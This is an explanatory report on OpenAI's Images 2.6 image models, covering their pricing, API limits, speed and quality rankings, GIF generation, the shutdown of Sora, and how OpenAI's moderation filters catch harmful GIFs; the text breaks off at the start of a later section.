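The bakery also wants a Christmas poster with twenty products, their prices, the opening hours and Pip the owl in a Santa hat. This needs Sunburst at high quality and high complexity, because the model has to fit in all twenty products with each price beside the right one, and the lettering has to be readable from across a shop. OpenAI used high quality for its own dense examples, which were a labeled biology diagram and a slide with charts and footnotes. The prompt should include every price in quotation marks, because the model may invent any that are missing.

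If the poster has one wrong price, the developer should edit it at low complexity instead of starting again, since the layout is already right.

### Prices

Flare and Sunburst cost the same per token. OpenAI published these rates in its November price list:

| Type of token | Price per million | Cached price per million |
|---|---|---|
| Text input | $5.00 | $1.25 |
| Image input | $8.00 | $2.00 |
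| Image output | $30.00 | None |

OpenAI charges the same rates for Flare and Sunburst, which is unusual for models of different sizes. Among its text models, for example, GPT-6 Astra costs a hundred times as much per token as GPT-6 Luna. Sunburst produces more detailed images than Flare but takes longer.

The cost of a request is the sum of its three parts:

Cost in dollars = (5 × text input tokens + 8 × image input tokens + 30 × image output tokens) ÷ 1,000,000

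An edit with 100 text tokens, 1,000 image input tokens and 2,000 image output tokens costs $0.0685. The prompt costs $0.0005, the reference picture $0.008 and the new picture $0.06. Output makes up almost 90% of the total, so shortening the prompt saves practically nothing.

Those counts are made up to show the arithmetic. The cost calculator in OpenAI's developer guide includes an estimate of 824 output tokens for one image from the 2.6 models, which would cost $0.02472. With the same prompt and reference picture as before, the edit would cost $0.03322, or about $33 for a thousand edits. The calculator has one entry for both Flare and Sunburst, which suggests that they use the same number of tokens at a given quality and size.

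The quality setting can greatly change how many output tokens a picture uses. On the models before GPT-Image-2, a 1024 by 1024 pixel picture took 272 tokens at low quality, 1,056 at medium and 4,160 at high, or about fifteen times as many at high as at low. The 2.6 models have their own counts, but drafting at low quality is still an obvious way to save money.

It is less clear whether complexity affects the bill. TrustList's *GPT Image 2.6 Flare* (2026), an entry in a software directory, lists complexity as a factor in a picture's cost. OpenAI says there is no separate fee for changing it, and the calculator uses quality and size. A picture that takes more planning could still use more billable tokens, so a developer with a large job can check by generating a few pictures at each level and comparing the token counts that the API returns.

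An app can show up to three previews of the unfinished picture while the customer waits. Each preview adds 100 output tokens, or 0.3 cents, so three would add more than a third to the output cost of the 824-token picture.

Customers using the 2.6 models probably can't get the cached rates yet. Caching gives a discount on input that OpenAI's servers have recently processed, such as a reference picture that appears in every request. For GPT-Image-2 and the 2.5 models, OpenAI applies the discount only in the Responses API, its conversational interface, which doesn't support the 2.6 models. OpenAI hasn't published a different rule for 2.6, so the full rates are the safer basis for a budget.

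OpenAI tells developers to track the cost per accepted image, because they also pay for failed ones. Suppose each attempt costs three cents on either model. If half of Flare's posters and three-quarters of Sunburst's are usable, a usable poster costs six cents with Flare and four with Sunburst. Flare might still be cheaper for icons, where less can go wrong.

A bug in a developer's software could also run up a large bill by sending the same request repeatedly. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records a July safeguard, a hard monthly limit after which affected API requests return an error.

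### What a GIF or an SVG costs

OpenAI lists no separate price for GIFs. They are probably billed as image output, at $30 per million tokens, but OpenAI doesn't say how the frames affect the token count. If each of nine frames used 824 tokens, the GIF would cost about 22 cents. If the whole GIF used only as many tokens as one still image, it would cost about 2.5 cents. At 100,000 GIFs a month, an app's bill would be about $22,000 in the first case and $2,500 in the second. A company working at that scale should make a few test GIFs and check their token counts before setting its own prices.

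An SVG has two charges, the usual $30 rate for the reference picture and the authoring model's rate for the conversion. OpenAI's guide doesn't name the authoring model or give its rate, so the total is hard to predict. Writing 2,000 tokens of code would add two cents at GPT-6.1 Sol's output rate of $10 per million tokens, or ten cents at GPT-6 Astra's $50. A complicated illustration needs more code than a plain logo and should cost more.

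Edits guided by markup have no surcharge. They cost the same per token as any other edit.

### Limits at launch, and whether they still hold

The 2.6 models could be used in fewer ways at launch than some earlier image models. TrustList's *GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst* (2026), which summarizes OpenAI's model page, reports that Sunburst worked only through the Images API and supported neither batch processing nor fine-tuning. TrustList lists the same two Images API endpoints for Flare. All of these limits appeared to remain when OpenAI last updated its public documentation in late November and early December.

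The lack of batch processing matters most to customers with large orders. In a batch, a developer submits many requests together and accepts a delay in return for a lower price. According to OpenAI, GPT-Image-2 had this option from its first day, at a 50% discount. OpenAI's 23 November price list still shows half-price rates for GPT-Image-2 but none for the 2.6 models. For 10,000 product pictures at 2,000 output tokens each, the output would cost $600 with Flare or Sunburst, compared with $300 for a GPT-Image-2 batch that used the same number of tokens. GPT-Image-2 can't make GIFs or SVGs, but that may not matter to a shop that only needs plain product shots.

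Fine-tuning means training a model further on a customer's own examples. The bakery might have used it to teach the model Pip's exact proportions from a few hundred drawings. Fine-tuning is unlikely to become available soon, since OpenAI has closed it to new users for all its models and is winding it down for existing ones. Reference images are the main substitute.

The restriction to the Images API affects conversational apps. In the Responses API, a customer can ask for a cat hugging an otter, then write "now make it look realistic", and a text model works out that the second message refers to the first picture. In early December, OpenAI still told developers to use one of the 2.5 models for this kind of editing. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-Image-2.5 Flare* confirms that the model works in both APIs.

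Developers can get a similar effect with 2.6 by writing more of their own code. The app has to store the latest picture and send it to the edits endpoint with each new instruction. If the instructions are vague, the app can first have a text model rewrite them. The edits endpoint also accepts file IDs if the request is in JSON, a common data format. This approach costs slightly less, because the Responses API charges for the text model's tokens on top of the picture.

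### Early users

Artlist, which supplies music, footage and AI tools to video makers, had added the new models by 8 November, four days after the launch. According to its help page (Artlist, 2026), its GPT Image 2.6 Vector tool makes SVG logos, icons and simple illustrations with either Flare or Sunburst. Artlist also offers 2.6 for ordinary pictures, edits with up to 16 reference images, and short GIF loops.

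Artlist's customers can choose low, medium or high quality, but not the xhigh or max settings available to developers. They also have a "Reasoning control", which is probably the complexity setting under another name. Artlist recommends OpenAI's image models for photorealism and for legible text on signs and packaging. However, Artlist earns money when people use these models, and its recommendation covers the whole family since GPT-Image-2, so it is weak evidence about 2.6 in particular.

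Simon Willison, an independent developer, read OpenAI's descriptions of the two models the day Images 2.5 came out in September and concluded on his blog that Sunburst was probably the stronger option. He also upgraded a small command-line program for making images so that it could send reference pictures with a prompt. Much of that work should carry over to 2.6, which uses the same endpoints and needs only a new model name for basic requests.

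## How fast and how good is Images 2.6?

Both published speed figures for Images 2.6 come from OpenAI, which says the new version generates images "50% faster than before" and that Flare can produce one in as little as six seconds at low quality.

### What "50% faster" means

Suppose an image used to take 30 seconds. If OpenAI has halved the wait, it now takes 15 seconds. If OpenAI has instead raised the rate by half, the model makes three images in the time it used to take to make two, so each takes 20 seconds. Making twenty versions of a mascot, one after another, used to take ten minutes and would now take either five minutes or six minutes and 40 seconds.

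Taken literally, "faster" describes a rate, so 20 seconds is the safer guess. But people also use the word loosely to mean that the wait is shorter by the stated percentage. When OpenAI launched Images 2.5 in September, it claimed up to 50% lower latency than Images 2.0, where latency is the time between a request and the finished image. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Images gets faster, with sharper details and more refined edits* (2026) reported this as "up to 50% faster", and OpenAI may have used the same shorthand in November. The November claim has no "up to", which suggests it describes a typical gain rather than the best case.

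Outside evidence supports the September claim. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reported that 2.5 made better images than GPT-Image-2 in less than half the time. 24/7 Wall St.'s *GPT Images 2.5 tops the image quality charts at the same price* (2026) reproduces the company's post. So OpenAI's previous speed claim was, if anything, modest, which makes the new one easier to believe. But the test covered 2.5, and the further gain in 2.6 still rests on OpenAI's word. If both gains apply to the same kind of image, one that took a minute in April would now take 15 to 20 seconds.

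The six-second figure is for the smaller model at its lowest quality setting, in the API, on a good run. *6秒出图、一句话生成GIF，OpenAI要和美图秀秀们抢生意了* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology news desk 凤凰网科技, puts the figure in its headline, where readers could easily mistake it for the normal wait. Sunburst takes longer, and higher quality or complexity can also add time. A GIF probably takes longer than a small still image too, because it normally has nine frames.

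While the 2.5 models remain available, developers can measure the gain in speed by sending both versions the same prompt at the same size and quality, perhaps twenty times each at the same hour, and comparing the median times. A single pair of timings could be misleading, because a busy server can slow down either model.

### How blind rankings measure quality

Image quality is partly a matter of taste, so the best-known rankings rely on votes. Arena, a website where the public compares AI models, runs one, and Artificial Analysis runs another. Voters see two pictures that different models made from the same prompt and pick the better one without seeing the models' names. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* converts these votes into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players.

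Only the gap between two scores matters. On the usual Elo scale, it gives the share of votes that the higher-rated model should win:

Expected share of wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap ÷ 400))

Two models with equal scores should each win half the votes. A 24-point lead means winning about 53% of votes, a difference few people would notice in everyday use. A 100-point lead means winning 64%, and a 242-point lead means 80%.

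A score on its own means little, because the whole scale can move. GPT-Image-2's score on Artificial Analysis fell from 1339 in June 2026 to 1171 in September, but its lead over the older GPT-Image-1.5 shrank only from 74 points to 66, or from about 60% of votes to 59%. Scores for new models are also less settled. HiDream-O1-Image-1.5, which joined the list shortly before the June snapshot, was level with GPT-Image-1.5 then but 85 points behind by September.

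Blind voting prevents a famous name from influencing the result, but voters' habits can still distort it. Arena found that people favored the answer on the left in some of its text comparisons, and it now corrects for this. Voters may also prefer an attractive poster without noticing that one of its prices is wrong, while a bakery would rather have a plainer poster with the right prices.

### Where OpenAI's models stood before the release

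OpenAI's two 2.5 models topped the late-September edition of Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, which came out about five weeks before Images 2.6. The table shows them with some of their main rivals. The win rates come from the formula above, and the prices are for 1024 by 1024 pixel images.

| Model | Company | Score | Votes 2.5 Sunburst should win against it | Price per 1,000 images |
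|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst | OpenAI | 1195 ± 9 | – | $210.70 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 Flare | OpenAI | 1189 ± 9 | 51% | $210.70 |
| GPT-Image-2 | OpenAI | 1171 ± 9 | 53% | $211.00 |
| Grok Imagine Image 2.0 | SpaceXAI | 1153 ± 11 | 56% | $60.00 |
| MAI-Image-2.6 | Microsoft | 1148 ± 10 | 57% | $38.90 |
| Nano Banana 2 | Google | 1124 ± 8 | 60% | $67.00 |
| Muse Image | Meta | 1112 ± 10 | 62% | $10.00 |
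| Seedream 5.0 Pro | ByteDance | 1079 ± 8 | 66% | $90.00 |

OpenAI led narrowly. Voters would have preferred Microsoft's picture to Sunburst's in more than four out of ten comparisons, and Microsoft's picture costs less than a fifth as much. (Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.6 is unrelated to OpenAI's Images 2.6, despite the shared number.) The six-point gap between Sunburst and Flare is within the margin of error. The votes covered only new pictures, so they don't measure Sunburst's consistency across edits.

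Artificial Analysis ran both 2.5 models at max, their highest quality setting. At $30 per million output tokens, the listed price implies about 7,000 tokens per image, more than eight times the 824 that OpenAI's calculator estimates for an image from the 2.6 models. The good scores and the six-second figure therefore come from opposite ends of the quality range. A low-quality Flare image might still be good enough for an icon, but the ranking doesn't cover images made at that setting.

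Arena gave OpenAI a much larger lead in April 2026, when it announced that GPT-Image-2 had scored 1,512, which was 242 points ahead of Nano Banana 2. With that lead, GPT-Image-2 should have won about 80% of votes between the two. On Artificial Analysis, its lead over Nano Banana 2 was 84 points in June and 47 in September, which correspond to 62% and 57%. The two sites have different voters and prompts, and Arena tested at medium quality while Artificial Analysis tested at high. Arena also updated its early launch score on 5 May to reflect votes from all its users, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

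The two sites also differ on Microsoft's model. It entered Arena's ranking in second place on 10 August, 79 points above its predecessor overall and 91 points above it for text, according to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026). On Artificial Analysis, the overall gap between the same two models was 45 points.

None of these scores is for Images 2.6. It may do better than 2.5, since OpenAI claims more precise editing, but making a model faster can also reduce detail. Only new votes can show which effect is larger, and anyone choosing a model now can check the live rankings for the two 2.6 names. Arena lists a new model only after it has collected enough votes, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly summary.

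Rivals have also released new models since September. Arena added Google's Nano Banana 2.1 on 6 October, and IT之家 reports that ByteDance's Seedream 5.5 entered the image ranking in 11th place in the last week of November, with 1,296 points. That score isn't directly comparable with GPT-Image-2's 1,512 in April, because seven months of votes and new models separate the two.

### What professionals preferred

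A vote between two pictures doesn't show which model suits a particular job. *Best AI Image Models 2026* (Rebules, 2026) describes a test in which thirteen production professionals compared leading models, including GPT-Image-2. Everypixel, which offers AI image generation, ran the test and published the results.

The professionals found no single best model. GPT-Image-2 was slow but strong on precise commercial work, where a picture has to follow the brief closely and look like a photograph. Nano Banana 2 suited quick revisions, Qwen Image 2 suited controlled editing, and a small version of FLUX.2 suited exploring early ideas. GPT-Image-2 ranked above real photographs in the overall comparison, but it had no statistically clear advantage when the professionals compared the two directly.

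The panel had only thirteen people, and OpenAI has since replaced the model twice. But slowness was the main complaint about GPT-Image-2, and both later releases address it. If 2.6 is as fast as OpenAI claims, designers have less reason, apart from price, to switch to another model for rough drafts.

### How the first GIFs turned out

Still-image rankings can't measure GIF quality, because voters compare single pictures and never see flaws such as a cat's stripes shifting between frames. Arena's log for the months before the launch has entries about rankings for images, image editing and video, but none about rankings for GIFs. The evidence on GIF quality therefore consists mostly of examples that OpenAI and journalists selected.

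凤凰网科技 tried the feature as soon as it appeared and got mixed results. Its reporter thought some GIFs of animals and cartoon characters came out quite well, and showed one of a dancing cat. The reporter then asked for Elon Musk performing a particular dance step, but the GIF looked rough and resembled neither Musk nor the dance.

That prompt was a harder test than the cat. Many different movements look right for a dancing cat, but viewers can spot mistakes in Musk's familiar face and in a named dance, which has specific steps in a set order. The model may not have learned the dance, or it may have learned the poses but combined them badly. Restrictions on depicting real people could also have affected the likeness. A GIF of a cartoon character doing the same dance and another of Musk waving would have helped to separate these explanations.

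Barlow's Halloween GIF for TechRadar started from a photo of Chester the cat, so the model had to preserve the look of a particular animal instead of inventing one. Barlow used "a fairly simple prompt", according to the article, so making a GIF from a photo takes little skill. But this one example doesn't show how reliably the tool preserves the look of other animals or people.

OpenAI's announcement also includes a commercial example. 凤凰网科技 reports that Town, which makes an AI office assistant, uses the new model to animate its characters typing. This small, repeating movement suits a short GIF. At least one company therefore found the results good enough for its product, although OpenAI had good reason to pick a satisfied customer.

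A few good examples show what the tool can do, but not how often it succeeds. Suppose one GIF in three has an obvious fault. A reporter who makes three would have about a 30% chance of seeing no faults, and someone who makes ten and publishes the best will almost always have a good one. A single failure, such as the one with the Musk prompt, is just as hard to interpret, because the next attempt might have worked.

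In a fair test, the testers would choose the prompts in advance and run each one perhaps ten times. The prompts should cover people, animals, products with labels and movements with steps in a set order. Reviewers who didn't know which tool had made each GIF could count jumps, changed details and wrong movements, and the testers would publish every result.

### Was OpenAI first?

OpenAI's competitors had models that could make short animations from a prompt or a photo well before November. Arena added Google's Gemini Omni Flash to its text-to-video ranking on 11 June, Meta's Muse Video on 7 July and a version of SpaceXAI's Grok Imagine Video on 5 September. Its separate ranking for models that animate an existing picture included an updated Google model from 27 August. OpenAI had also offered video itself, through Sora.

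Chinese companies are also strong in this field. ByteDance's Seedance models placed sixth and seventh in Arena's video ranking, and Alibaba's Wan 3.0 placed eighth, according to the mid-November edition of IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026).

ChatGPT could already help users make GIFs by writing code. Vlk's Czech news report, *ChatGPT vám nově vytvoří a upraví animovaný GIF*, describes the change as a move to true GIFs that users can edit frame by frame. Oberoi's headline includes the word "finally", which suggests that OpenAI was not early.

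OpenAI could still have been the first major company to put a one-step GIF maker with frame editing into a general chat assistant. Proving this much narrower claim would require checking what every rival assistant offered in early November. Vlk and 凤凰网 describe the feature only as new to ChatGPT.

The difference between the formats matters more to users than who came first. A video model is better for showing a cat leaping off a sofa. If the user wants a GIF of a nodding cat for a group chat, ChatGPT's GIF maker saves them from having to convert a clip and lets them correct one bad frame without replacing the rest.

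Images 2.6 also competes with ordinary design software. 凤凰网科技 argues that it threatens companies that charge for simple retouching, layout or format conversion, now that ChatGPT can do more of this work. The article names Meitu, a Chinese photo-editing company, along with Canva and Adobe. But Meitu's revenue grew 22.1% in the first half of 2026, when ChatGPT could already edit images, so the threat had not yet visibly hurt its sales.

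Some design companies use OpenAI's models instead of competing with them. Figma Weave, a tool for building reusable creative workflows, and the photo editor Picsart were early partners for Images 2.6. Adobe competes partly on legal safety. It trained its early Firefly models mainly on its own stock library, openly licensed work and public domain material, and it offers some business customers contractual protection against copyright claims. An advertiser worried about a lawsuit might value that protection more than a slightly higher score in a blind ranking.

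## Is GIF creation a replacement for Sora?

GIFs replace only a small part of Sora, the video service that OpenAI closed in 2026. Sora made clips with sound, and in its last months it had its own social network. ChatGPT's GIF maker can replace it for short silent loops, such as a dancing cat. People may still connect the two because OpenAI scheduled the last part of Sora to shut down on 24 September, six weeks before it released Images 2.6.

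### What Sora was

Sora was the name of OpenAI's video models and later of an app built around them. OpenAI presented the first model in February 2024. eMarketer's *OpenAI to discontinue Sora app as Disney exits partnership* reports that the filmmaker Tyler Perry paused an $800 million studio expansion after seeing a demonstration. The public got access in December 2024. According to OpenAI's *Sora System Card*, users could start from text, an image or an existing video and make high-definition clips up to 20 seconds long.

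OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) introduced the second Sora model on 30 September 2025, which could generate dialogue and sound effects that matched the picture. The company also had a research aim, as it believed that models trained on large amounts of video would help AI understand the physical world.

The Sora app came out with the new model and let users insert themselves into short videos and share them in the app. OpenAI hoped to win some of the attention, and possibly the advertising money, that short videos bring to TikTok and YouTube, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026). The app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026).

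### How OpenAI shut it down

OpenAI announced the closure on 24 March 2026, less than six months after the app launched. Fortune (2026) describes the announcement as a four-sentence post with few details, published shortly after the Wall Street Journal reported the plan. According to VideoWeek (2026), Altman told staff the same day that OpenAI would close every product that used its video models, including the version for developers.

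The Sora app and website shut down on 26 April. OpenAI gave developers until 24 September to move their software off the Sora API. The website had also made still images, as The Decoder points out, so some of its users had a reason to move to ChatGPT.

In August, OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* still linked to a page where users could export their videos, and OpenAI urged them to do so as soon as possible. OpenAI said it would email users if it could offer a final export window, and would then permanently delete all their Sora data, but it gave no date for the deletion. Anyone who had bought credits could spend them on Codex instead.

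### The Disney partnership

The closure also ended a deal with Disney that OpenAI had announced three months earlier. Disney would have invested $1 billion in OpenAI and let Sora's users choose from more than 200 Disney, Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars characters for their clips. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Drops Sora Short-Form AI Video Platform* (2026) notes that the investment still depended on final agreements and approvals. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026), the deal was entirely in stock warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price), with no cash fee for the characters.

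Disney also planned to show selected Sora videos on Disney+. TheWrap reports that the license covered ChatGPT's image generator too, so the collapsed plan included still pictures of Disney characters.

Axios' source said no money ever changed hands. Disney told reporters that it respected OpenAI's decision "to exit the video generation business", according to The Decoder.

Accounts differ on how much warning Disney had. *Michael Traube Discusses Industry Implications After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown*, the law firm Hughes Hubbard's summary of comments by one of its lawyers, says the news reportedly blindsided Disney. But *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Is Still in Talks With Disney* (Weprin, 2026) reports that Altman said he had given Disney's chief executive, Josh D'Amaro, and his predecessor, Bob Iger, a heads-up. Both accounts could be true if Altman called shortly before the announcement. According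 to Weprin's headline, the two companies were still talking in early April.

### Why OpenAI gave up on video

An OpenAI spokesperson briefly explained the Sora shutdown, citing the company's need to focus and the growing demand for computing power, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*. Most of the detail comes from reporters, who got some of it from unnamed sources.

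Sora was expensive, but published estimates differ widely. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Kotaku, reported that it lost roughly a million dollars a day, citing "a person familiar with the matter". Forbes put the running cost at about $15 million a day, according to Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site that took the figure from CNN. The first figure is a loss and the second is a cost, so both could be right only if Sora earned about $14 million a day. The Journal's figure is safer because its source apparently knew the company's finances.

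A statement by Bill Peebles, then the head of Sora, is stronger evidence than either estimate. In late October 2025, before downloads peaked, he wrote that the app's economics were "currently completely unsustainable", according to Machine Herald. OpenAI therefore had a cost problem while Sora was still popular.

The Sora app peaked at about a million users and later fell to around 500,000, according to The Decoder's report on the Journal's investigation. Axios reports a 45% drop in downloads by January, while Machine Herald reports a 70% drop from the November peak and a 34% drop in daily users. Downloads can fall faster than use because they count only new users.

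Falling use can't be the whole explanation, since fewer users also mean lower computing costs. But it left OpenAI little hope of building a social network that could pay for itself. A loss of $1 million a day across 500,000 users is $2 per user per day, or about $60 a month.

OpenAI was also changing its priorities. According to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Kills Sora and Loses Disney’s $1B Investment* (2026), the Journal reported the week before the closure that Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, had told the company to stop being distracted by "side quests". OpenAI wanted to put its chips and staff into coding tools and products for businesses, where Anthropic was a strong competitor.

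*OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that the Sora team had proposed training another model to make videos inside ChatGPT, and that the high cost led OpenAI to cancel video generation altogether. By then, Sora 2 Pro, the more capable version, ranked only 19th for text-to-video on Artificial Analysis.

Disputes over characters and likenesses made Sora harder to defend. The film studios' trade association, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the actor Bryan Cranston objected to Sora, according to TheWrap, and Altman responded by changing the copyright controls. VideoWeek argues that Sora's weak safeguards exposed OpenAI to lawsuits. The Journal found that some people at OpenAI worried that low-quality videos would damage its brand. But OpenAI didn't give any of this as a reason, and the Disney deal had shown that at least one big studio was willing to license its characters.

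The change in priorities has the best support, because OpenAI's statement and the Journal's reporting agree on it. High costs and a shrinking audience then made Sora an easy product to cut. PetaPixel wondered at the time whether OpenAI's image generator would survive the new strategy, but OpenAI released three new versions of it in the next eight months.

### A Sora clip and a GIF side by side

Sora 2 clips normally lasted 10 or 15 seconds, and some could last up to 25, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. The table compares them with GIFs from Images 2.6, on the assumption that Sora used the cinema rate of 24 frames a second.

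| | Sora 2 | GIFs in Images 2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Usually 10 or 15 seconds | 1.8 seconds at the API's default setting |
| Frame rate | 24 a second (assumed) | 5 a second at the default setting |
| Sound | Dialogue and effects | None |
| Realism | Trained on video to follow physics more closely | Subject stays recognizable between frames |
| Editing | Users prompt for a new version of the clip | Users change the speed or correct one frame |
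| Sharing | A social feed in the app | Users send the file through other apps |

Length is the least informative row because a developer can lengthen a GIF by showing each frame for longer. Sixteen frames shown for two seconds each make a 32-second GIF, which is longer than any Sora clip but plays as a slideshow.

The difference in realism shows most when something falls, splashes or collides. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* lists more accurate physics among the model's main improvements. If a cat knocks a glass off a table, a video model has to show the glass speeding up as it falls and the water spreading across the floor. A nine-frame GIF can skip most of that by showing the glass on the edge, then in the air, then in pieces. Viewers will fill in the rest, which is enough for a joke in a group chat but not for a scene in a film.

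GIFs are easier to correct than videos because a user can fix a single frame. If a cat's tail disappears for half a second in a video, the user might have to restore it in twelve frames and make it move smoothly through all of them. Regenerating the clip would usually be simpler, but something else might change.

### Why 40 times the frames doesn't mean 40 times the computing

A ten-second clip at 24 frames a second has 240 frames. That is 40 times as many as a six-frame GIF, about 27 times as many as a GIF with the default nine frames, and 15 times as many as one with the maximum of sixteen.

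These ratios don't measure how much more computing the clip needs, partly because the frames differ in size. A 1280 by 720 Sora frame has 921,600 pixels, while a frame of OpenAI's sample monkey GIF has 262,144. The clip therefore has about 141 times as many pixels as a six-frame GIF with frames of that size.

Video models also save work because neighboring frames are similar. They usually compress a clip before processing it, and may treat several frames as one unit. If a model combined every four frames, it would process a 240-frame clip as 60 units. This saves less work for a GIF, because its few frames differ more from one another.

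The amount of computation can grow faster than the number of parts in a clip. If a model compares every part with every other part, ten times as many parts require a hundred times as many comparisons. Designers can limit this by having the model compare only nearby parts, but a character may then stop looking the way it did at the start of the clip.

The "40 times" figure compares only the number of frames. The computation required also depends on the size of the model and how many times it refines the picture. Sora had to generate sound too, while Images 2.6 may spend time planning before it draws. Outsiders can't calculate the actual ratio without these details for both products, but a ten-second clip almost certainly takes much more computation than a GIF.

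Even cheap GIFs could become expensive for OpenAI if people make enough of them. Suppose a video clip needs 100 times as much computing as a GIF, and each of Sora's last 500,000 users made one clip a day. Fifty million GIFs a day would need as much computing as those clips. Fifty million is only about one-eleventh of the number of images people now make each day with OpenAI's tools.

### Are GIFs OpenAI's return to motion?

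GIF creation can be seen as a return of Sora because OpenAI again offers a way to turn a prompt or a photo into a moving picture. A Sora user who liked to animate a pet can make a simple version in ChatGPT. OpenAI presents GIFs as a way to "bring motion to your images" and suggests using them as storyboards to plan a video.

OpenAI also added a notice to its old Sora 2 announcement, saying that the product is gone and inviting readers to create images in ChatGPT. Any company might add such a link when it closes a product, and the notice doesn't mention GIFs. But it does suggest that OpenAI wanted people looking for Sora to try its image tools next.

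The suggestion to use GIFs for storyboards is weak evidence that they replace Sora, because a storyboard is only a plan for a video. OpenAI no longer sells a tool for making the video itself, so a filmmaker who plans a scene with GIFs still has to shoot it or use another company's video model.

GIF creation may not be a "return" to moving images for ChatGPT, because reports conflict on whether it ever had video functions. VideoWeek reported in March that OpenAI would close the video functions inside ChatGPT, which implies that they existed. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just killed Sora as company readies IPO and new 'Spud' model* says OpenAI shelved its plans to add them, which fits the report that the Sora team had only proposed a video model for ChatGPT. If Tom's Guide is right, Sora's videos came from a separate app and website, and GIFs brought motion to ChatGPT's own image tools for the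 first time.

At the launch, gen-ai.news wrote that GIFs bring OpenAI closer to "lightweight motion graphics" without fully crossing into video generation. That description fits better than calling the GIF maker a replacement for Sora, because it is part of an image release, is limited to sixteen frames and produces no sound. It also doesn't require OpenAI to generate hundreds of frames per request or build an audience for a new social network, both of which made Sora costly to run.

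### What has happened to Sora since

Sora may return through another company. In September 2026, The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head* reported that Peebles was starting a video company with Katzenberg, a veteran Hollywood executive. They planned to train their own models and win over filmmakers. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported that OpenAI might let a startup revive the model.

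凤凰网's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026) gives more details from that report. The startup in the talks was the one Peebles and Katzenberg founded with Sujay Jaswa, a former Dropbox finance chief. It would adapt Sora and sell software or services based on it, and OpenAI would receive shares in return. The two sides had not settled whether the startup would get the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which AI companies usually guard closely. Neither had commented publicly by 13 October.

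If the deal goes through, OpenAI would profit from professional video without paying to run the service. The talks also make it less likely that OpenAI intended GIFs as Sora's successor. The talks became public three weeks before Images 2.6 came out, and they concern different customers, who need longer scenes and precise control.

OpenAI's list of releases that autumn, from 22 September to 4 November, includes several versions of GPT-6 and then Images 2.6, but no video product.

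In March, OpenAI said Sora's research team would keep working on simulations of the physical world to help robots with practical tasks. But on 20 November, 钛媒体's *OpenAI印证了梁文锋的“预言”* reported that OpenAI had cut its robotics team. It also said that GPT-6.2 Astra, a general-purpose model, had come first in a test of controlling real robot arms. OpenAI may therefore see less need for specialized robotics work, including the work Sora's researchers were meant to support. The cut removes one of the reasons OpenAI gave for continuing its video research, though it doesn't show that the company has stopped all of it.

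## How well do the safeguards catch harmful GIFs?

OpenAI's filters seem to miss a larger share of harmful GIFs than of harmful still pictures. The system card for Images 2.6, OpenAI's document on the model's risks, safety tests and safeguards, reports an overall recall of 77.7% for GIF moderation. At that rate, the filters would catch 777 of every 1,000 GIFs that break OpenAI's rules and miss the other 223.

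### Why harmless frames can make a harmful GIF

A filter for still pictures checks what is visible in one picture, but viewers of a GIF also infer what happens between frames. For example, a GIF could show a real election worker at a counting table, holding a ballot in the first frame, with a hand near a pocket in the second, and with empty hands in the third. Each frame could be an ordinary picture of somebody at work, but together they show the worker stealing a vote.

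A GIF can also be sexual or violent even if no single frame is. Two clothed adults standing close together may look like dancers in every frame, while their repeated movement makes the loop sexual. If one frame shows a man raising his arm and the next shows another man on the floor, viewers infer a punch that they never see.

ChatGPT's editing tools make harmful GIFs harder to catch, because users can change the speed of a finished GIF or replace a single frame. A new frame can change the meaning of the frames around it, and a filter that checked only the new frame would miss that. Checking the whole loop again after every edit would be safer.

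Checking frames one by one also produces more false alarms. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless frames, and its errors are independent, it will flag almost 9% of harmless nine-frame GIFs and 15% of sixteen-frame ones. The real increase should be smaller because neighboring frames look alike. But a company that relaxes its filter to avoid these errors will also let more harmful frames through.

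A better filter checks the frames in order or uses a description of the whole scene. For Sora 2, OpenAI ran the output frames, audio transcripts and written scene descriptions through its safety models. A description can include the worker pocketing the ballot, even if that action falls between two frames. GIFs have no soundtrack, so the filter has less evidence to use.

### From the request to the finished GIF

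The safeguards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 each built on the previous version's, so the earlier system cards are a reasonable guide to the order of the checks in 2.6. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, dated 8 September 2026, describes checks before, during and after image generation.

If a user uploads a photo of a colleague and asks for a GIF of the colleague undressing, a language model first compares the request with OpenAI's policies, which should lead it to refuse before the image model receives anything.

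If it doesn't, a second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, examines the prompt and the photo. The two need to be judged together because "remove the jacket" is a normal instruction for a photo of a jacket on a chair but may be abusive for a photo of a colleague. OpenAI's list of safeguards includes this combined analysis for 2.5 but did not for 2.0.

If the request passes, the image model produces an output, and the safety reasoning model checks it before the user sees it. This last check matters most when the prompt is vague. If a prompt asks for one man to hit another, the earlier checks can catch it from the wording, even if no frame shows the blow. If the prompt only asks for "an argument", the output check has to interpret the frames.

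In OpenAI's test on still pictures, the prompt check and the image check caught more together than either would have alone. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports that the model made 685 violating pictures in its standard mode. The prompt check alone would have caught 529 of them (77.2%), and the image check alone 598 (87.3%). Together they caught 658 (96.1%), because the prompt check flagged 60 pictures that the image check missed.

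### How much harm gets through

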